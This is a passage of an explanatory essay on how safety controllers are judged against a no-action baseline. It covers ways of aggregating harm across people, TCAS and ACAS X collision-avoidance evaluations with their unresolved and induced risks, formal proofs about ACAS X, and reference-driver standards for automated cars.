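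If a designer changes a controller only when expected benefit exceeds expected harm, the changes can't lead back to an earlier version, because each one raises expected utility. This remains true when harm gets extra weight, so that expected benefit must exceed (1 + λ) times expected harm, with λ ≥ 0.

### Harm to many people

The obvious way to measure harm to a group is to add up everyone's expected harm. In the 2026 revision of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues show that this avoids one problem with maximising total utility. Suppose five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy passer-by called Billy could supply all five. Killing Billy would maximise total utility, but if the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, it would harm him, while leaving him alone would harm nobody.

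However, a sum ignores how harm is distributed. Harming one person by 1 unit for certain gives the same total as exposing each of n people to a 1/n chance of that harm, but people find it especially troubling to single out one victim. Harming 1,000 people out of 100,000 also seems worse if they all belong to one disadvantaged group than if they are chosen at random.

Beckers and colleagues suggest listing in advance the groups that need protection, then adding a penalty α to the total if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than β. We can apply this to a warehouse with 20 drivers and 80 people on foot, over 1,000 runs of the cart, with "nobody is hurt" as the default.

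| | Controller | Coasting |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected harm | 114 | 1,000 |
| Average per driver | 5.7 | 0 |
| Average per person on foot | 0 | 12.5 |
| Average for everyone | 1.14 | 10 |
| Largest excess over the average | 4.56 | 2.5 |

If β is 3, the penalty applies to the controller but not to coasting. When α is above 886, coasting therefore ranks above the controller, although it does nearly nine times as much harm. Most workers are on foot, so their injuries raise the average to which the rule compares them. Reporting each group's harm separately would avoid this problem.

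Sums can also conflict with how people treat small probabilities. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car has a fatal accident on one trip in a million at the speed limit, and on one in two million at 80% of the limit. The slower car has higher expected utility and lower expected harm, but most people prefer the faster one. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce this preference by replacing each probability with a weight and setting the weight for a fatal accident to zero. People can also overweight small probabilities. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which led to more deaths overall.

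Such weights also explain an apparent circle described by the philosopher Alastair Norcross:

- One death seems worse than five million headaches.
- The headaches seem worse than five million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of death by driving to buy medicine.
- Five million people facing the same risk from poisonous gas seems worse than one death.

Beckers and colleagues explain that people ignore the familiar risk of driving but give too much weight to the unfamiliar risk of gas.

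An explanation of how people judge risks doesn't justify using the same weights in verification. Over a billion trips, the faster cars would have about 1,000 fatal accidents and the slower ones about 500, and a weight of zero leaves this difference out of the comparison. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people may have good reason to accept more risk from activities that are part of normal life, but they leave it to policymakers to decide how much that should matter.

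### What a verifier would check

Each position leads to a different check. The last column shows each check applied to the cart's controller, with coasting as the alternative and harm counted person by person.

| Position | Check | Result for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcomes | Expected cost is no higher than the reference's | Passes, with 0.114 against 1.0 |
| No needless harm | No available rule has an expected cost at least as low and less expected harm | Passes, because every other rule for this alarm has a higher expected cost |
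| Extra weight on harm | Expected benefit is more than (1 + λ) times expected harm | Passes if λ is below about 7.8 |
| Fair distribution | No listed group's average harm is far above the general average | Fails in the warehouse example if β is 3 |

Only the first check can always be done with each policy's separate outcome rates. An upper limit on harm is enough to prove that a controller passes the third. The verifier can report the largest λ at which the controller still passes, instead of choosing a value. Readers can then decide whether they would give harm more weight than that.

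## What have comparisons with and without a safety controller shown in practice?

Aviation engineers have compared a safety controller with inaction since the 1980s. Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system, which detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision looks imminent. Engineers judge it mainly by the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision when the system is used divided by the probability when it is not. A car that nobody steers soon crashes, so regulators and developers compare automated cars with models of human drivers instead of with inaction.

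### Two aircraft and one minute

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is compulsory on large passenger aircraft. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, works out their range and altitude from the replies, and projects both flight paths forward in straight lines (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007, *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*). Between 15 and 35 seconds before a predicted collision, it issues an advisory such as "climb, climb". The pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand. If the other aircraft, called the intruder, also has TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

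Inaction here means issuing no advisories, so both aircraft continue as they were going to. Chludzinski (1999), describing programs for analysing TCAS, calls this the "planned encounter" and uses it as the reference.

Real collisions are far too rare to compare. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the current rate for passenger jets at about one in 650 million flight hours. Engineers therefore count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Probably fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. Even near collisions are rare, so the encounters come from a statistical model of air traffic:

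1. Collect radar tracks and pick out pairs of aircraft that pass close to each other. The American model that Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, used draws on 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters.
2. Fit a probability distribution to the tracks. One part of the model gives the aircraft's starting altitudes, speeds and positions, and another gives the way they change from one moment to the next.
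3. Sample new encounters of about a minute each. Dangerous ones are oversampled, and each encounter gets a weight that corrects for this.
4. Simulate every encounter without the system and then with it. A model pilot either follows the advisory after 5 seconds or ignores it.

Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, write the result as

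risk ratio = Σ wᵢ P(near collision in encounter i, with the system) / Σ wᵢ P(near collision in encounter i, without it)

where wᵢ is the weight of encounter i. A single encounter has a probability, rather than a plain yes or no, because altimeters are inaccurate and the true vertical distance is uncertain.

The warehouse cart's risk ratio is 0.38, since somebody is hurt on 3.8% of runs with the controller and on 10% with coasting.

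### What TCAS achieves

Espindle and colleagues simulated 500,000 encounters with two versions of TCAS. In every case the pilot of the first aircraft follows the advisories.

| Intruder | Risk ratio, version 7.0 | Risk ratio, version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Has TCAS, pilot follows it | 1.61% | 1.59% |
| Has TCAS, pilot ignores it | 9.85% | 9.61% |
| Has no TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% |

TCAS cuts collision risk about eightfold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both pilots comply. According to Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) requires the risk with a collision avoidance system to be at most 18% of the risk without one when the other aircraft has no system, and at most 4% when it does.

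These figures are for TCAS in American traffic. With an older model of European traffic, version 7.0 had a risk ratio of 23.1% against intruders without TCAS, nearly twice the American figure and above ICAO's limit. Espindle and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how many aircraft fly level, because TCAS predicts the altitude of a climbing or descending aircraft less accurately. In American encounters 60% to 75% of aircraft fly level, compared with 35% to 55% in European ones. Within the American model, the ratio for version 7.0 was 10.8% when the intruder flew level and 16.1% when it didn't.

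A lower risk ratio doesn't mean fewer near collisions, however, because the ratio measures how much of the risk the system removes, not how much there was to begin with. Encounters were seven times as frequent in the American data. If no intruder had TCAS, the American figures would give about 6.5 near collisions per million flight hours with version 7.0, and the European figures about 1.5.

The reference run can also include effects of the system under test. Most aircraft in modern radar recordings have TCAS, and some of their pilots were following its advisories at the time. A model built from these tracks would include some of the benefit of TCAS even in the run without it. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes a newer European model that corrects for this. Where a recording showed that an aircraft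 had received an advisory, the modellers removed the advisory's effect from the track.

The results also depend on how pilots are modeled. The gap between 1.61% and 9.85% comes entirely from one pilot ignoring the advisories. Londner and Moss, in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, point out that in the usual models, pilots are equally likely to respond in every encounter. If pilots respond less often in certain kinds of encounter, simulations can underestimate the risk in those encounters.

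### Collisions that the system causes

The risk ratio is an average, so it could hide harm in the same way as the cart's expected cost. Aviation deals with this by splitting the ratio into unresolved and induced near collisions. Unresolved near collisions happen both with and without the system. Induced ones happen only with it, so in those cases the controller made people worse off than inaction would have. Espindle and colleagues report both parts, and their figures for version 7.0 amount to the following for every 1,000 near collisions that would happen without TCAS:

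| | Both pilots follow TCAS | One pilot ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | 987 | 946 |
| Unresolved | 13 | 54 |
| Induced | 3 | 45 |
| Total with TCAS | 16 | 99 |

TCAS prevents over 300 near collisions for each one it induces when both pilots comply, and about 21 when one pilot ignores it. In the second case, TCAS induces nearly half of the near collisions that remain. An investigator who looked only at the near collisions that occurred would miss the ones TCAS prevented and judge it much too harshly.

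The 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows how a system can induce an accident. TCAS told one aircraft to descend and the other to climb, but an air traffic controller had told the second to descend, and its pilots obeyed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided. Without TCAS, only one of them would have been told to descend, so they might well have missed each other. TCAS could have reversed its advice when the second aircraft failed to climb, but version 7.0 often did this too late or not at all. Version 7.1 was partly a response to this fault.

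Espindle and colleagues also compare the two versions encounter by encounter. If both pilots comply, moving everyone to version 7.1 would prevent 11.8 near collisions per billion flight hours and cause 0.67 new ones. The net reduction of 11.1 matches the fall in the overall rate from about 816 to 805. The table probably contains a misprint for encounters in which the intruder's pilot ignores TCAS. It lists 187 near collisions prevented and 6.3 caused, a net fall of about 181, but the risk ratios imply a net fall of only about 120. The 6.3 should probably be 63, which would mean that the upgrade causes about one near collision for every three it prevents in these encounters.

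### The same risk, counted three ways

Whether a near collision counts as induced depends on how the simulator pairs the runs with and without the system. Altimeter error is the clearest example. In a EUROCONTROL illustration, the altimeters of two aircraft show them passing 60 feet apart if nobody acts, and 330 feet apart if the pilots follow the system. With a typical spread of altimeter errors, EUROCONTROL's formulas give a probability of about 52% that the aircraft are really within 100 feet of each other without the system, and 4.8% with it.

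The risk ratio for this encounter is 4.8/52, or about 9%, but the errors in the two runs are related.

| Method | Unresolved | Induced |
|---|---|---|
| Same altimeter errors in both runs | 0 | 4.8% |
| Independent errors in each run | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| EUROCONTROL's convention | 4.8% | 0 |

Following an advisory doesn't change an aircraft's altimeter, so the altimeter errors should be the same in the runs with and without the advisory. If they are, no error puts the aircraft within 100 feet of each other in both runs. All the remaining risk is then induced, meaning that it arises only when the pilot follows the advisory, even though the system cut the total risk by about nine tenths.

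EUROCONTROL considers this misleading, because people take induced risk to mean that the system is at fault. It therefore counts the risk as unresolved whenever the system increases the vertical separation, unless the system does so by making the aircraft cross each other's altitude. This convention is sensible for finding faults in the system's logic, but it is too lenient as a measure of harm, because somebody who dies in one of these collisions would have lived without the system. Anyone comparing induced risk across two studies has to check which convention each one uses.

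Pairing also makes it easier to tell which of two systems is better. If both face the same encounters, chance variation in those encounters affects them equally, so it takes far fewer simulations to detect a small difference between them. EUROCONTROL uses matched pairs for this reason wherever it can.

### ACAS X against TCAS

TCAS relies on many hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table computed in advance from a Markov decision process, with a large penalty for a near collision and small ones for alerts. EUROCONTROL compared ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, with TCAS 7.1 on 9 million simulated European encounters, and ACAS Xa mostly did better.

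| Encounters | ACAS Xa | TCAS 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All intruders, pilots comply | Risk ratio 3.7% to 4.2% | Risk ratio about 4.9% |
| Both aircraft have a system, pilots comply | Below 0.2% | Below 0.2% |
| Both have a system, one pilot ignores it | Up to 47% less risk than TCAS | – |
| Both have a system, 5,000 to 13,500 feet | More induced risk | Safer |

These simulations leave out errors in tracking the other aircraft. The ratios aren't directly comparable with the American ones, because the traffic and the scoring differ. In the first row, the lower figure for ACAS Xa applies when intruders broadcast their own position. Simulations of recorded encounters also produced about 60% fewer advisories. Pilots who get too many needless alerts may stop trusting them.

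In the altitude band in the last row, ACAS Xa sometimes tells a pilot to level off in a way that takes the aircraft through the intruder's altitude. This can bring together two aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other. EUROCONTROL found with more than 99% confidence that TCAS was safer than ACAS Xa in this band when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

The European criteria that EUROCONTROL used as a guide require a risk ratio at least 5% below that of TCAS and, separately, no increase in induced risk across the airspace as a whole. ACAS Xa met both. It did worse in one altitude band, but the criteria allow a marginal loss in one band if the overall benefit is substantial, and EUROCONTROL judged this loss to be about a tenth of the overall gain. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa, monitoring it in service and looking for ways to reduce the induced risk. EASA,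 the European Union's aviation safety agency, has since worked on rules that would let aircraft carry either system.

Random sampling is a slow way to find encounters in which a new system does worse. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches for them directly. It runs one simulator with ACAS X and another with TCAS, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chance events to find the most likely encounter that ends in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. This gives engineers specific cases to fix. It doesn't give the probability of such cases, and a search that finds none doesn't prove that there are none.

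### What the proofs about ACAS X establish

Other researchers have tried to prove that ACAS X prevents near collisions altogether. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) reports that the full ACAS X table is too large to verify directly, because it divides the possible situations into more than 29 million regions, which produce at least half a trillion cases. The paper instead gives a formula for each advisory's safe region, which is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows that advisory will stay clear of the intruder. If ACAS X only gave advisories whose safe region contained the aircraft, no near collision could happen.

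Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues model the encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre freely within a limit on its acceleration. They prove that from inside the safe region, the pilot can always avoid the intruder. The limit is necessary because no pilot can be sure of escaping a more agile aircraft.

This guarantee is absolute, whereas the risk ratio compares outcomes with and without the system. Suppose two aircraft are already so close that no manoeuvre is certain to separate them. They are outside every safe region, so the theorem doesn't apply, yet an advisory might still reduce the probability of a collision from 90% to 30%. A comparison with inaction would show that improvement. It would also distinguish this encounter from one in which the aircraft would have missed each other if the system had issued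 no advisory, which the theorem doesn't cover either.

Inside a safe region, a proof that no near collision can happen with the system is a stronger result than a risk ratio. It rules out both unresolved and induced near collisions, whatever would have happened without the system, and it doesn't require a reference, an encounter model or a way of pairing runs. But the proof covers only near collisions. When two airliners missed each other over Japan in 2001, a violent evasive manoeuvre injured people on board. A proof that aircraft stay apart can't rule out such injuries, and a risk ratio doesn't count them separately.

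### Cars and model drivers

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, sets numerical values for how a competent and careful driver reacts. When another car cuts in, the model driver notices the danger once that car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and the braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, the driver's car travels about 19 metres between noticing the danger and starting to slow down.

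A collision counts as preventable if this driver would have avoided it. The automated system should avoid all preventable collisions but is allowed to crash in the others. A later amendment added a second model driver, who anticipates danger and starts braking sooner, and gently. The two drivers don't always avoid the same collisions, so the choice between them affects which collisions a manufacturer's system has to avoid.

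The newer UN regulation and Britain's Act, whose standard was still not in force in late 2026, leave open details such as how quickly a competent driver reacts. Someone has to decide the reaction time before either can be used to judge a particular crash.

In 2022 the robotaxi company Waymo published a comparison of its software with its own reference driver, a model of a person who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. This is a higher standard than most people meet. Waymo reconstructed 16 fatal crashes from Arizona and replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, first with the model driver and then with its software. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

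The reference driver is a demanding standard, but the evidence is limited. In a sample of 16 crashes, these percentages mean that the software would have avoided 12 and the reference driver 10. The totals also allow for as many as four crashes that the reference driver would have avoided and the software would not. Waymo designed the software, the reference driver and the test.

A more basic limitation is that every case in the sample was a crash. The sample can therefore show which human crashes the software would have prevented, but not which crashes it would cause where the actual driver would have passed without incident. In aviation, these would be called induced collisions. EUROCONTROL's set of encounters avoids this problem by including many in which the aircraft would have missed each other anyway, so that induced near collisions can be detected.

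### Where the two fields differ

| | Aircraft | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reference | Regulators and standards bodies, who use the planned encounter | Regulators for the UN model, the developer for Waymo's |
| What stays the same in both runs | Planned flight paths and, in EUROCONTROL's method, altimeter errors | The events leading up to the conflict |
| What the result measures | Average risk, with induced risk reported separately | Preventable crashes, or average crash and injury rates |

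This comparison is easier to make in aviation than on the road. Using the planned encounter as the baseline requires no judgement about what a good pilot would do, and anyone outside the two cockpits has little time to react. An intruder without TCAS keeps to its planned path in both runs, which is a form of replay. That assumption is reasonable over a few seconds, but much less so for road users, who constantly react to each other.

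Aviation also comes closer to measuring harm to individuals, partly by luck. A near collision endangers the people in both aircraft, who are usually the same people with or without the system, so an unresolved one doesn't shift harm from one person to another. With the cart, by contrast, the same run can injure the driver behind under one policy and the pedestrian under the other, yet the count of unresolved accidents would be the same. Cars can shift harm in the same way, so a crash rate for the whole road can't show whether anyone is worse off.
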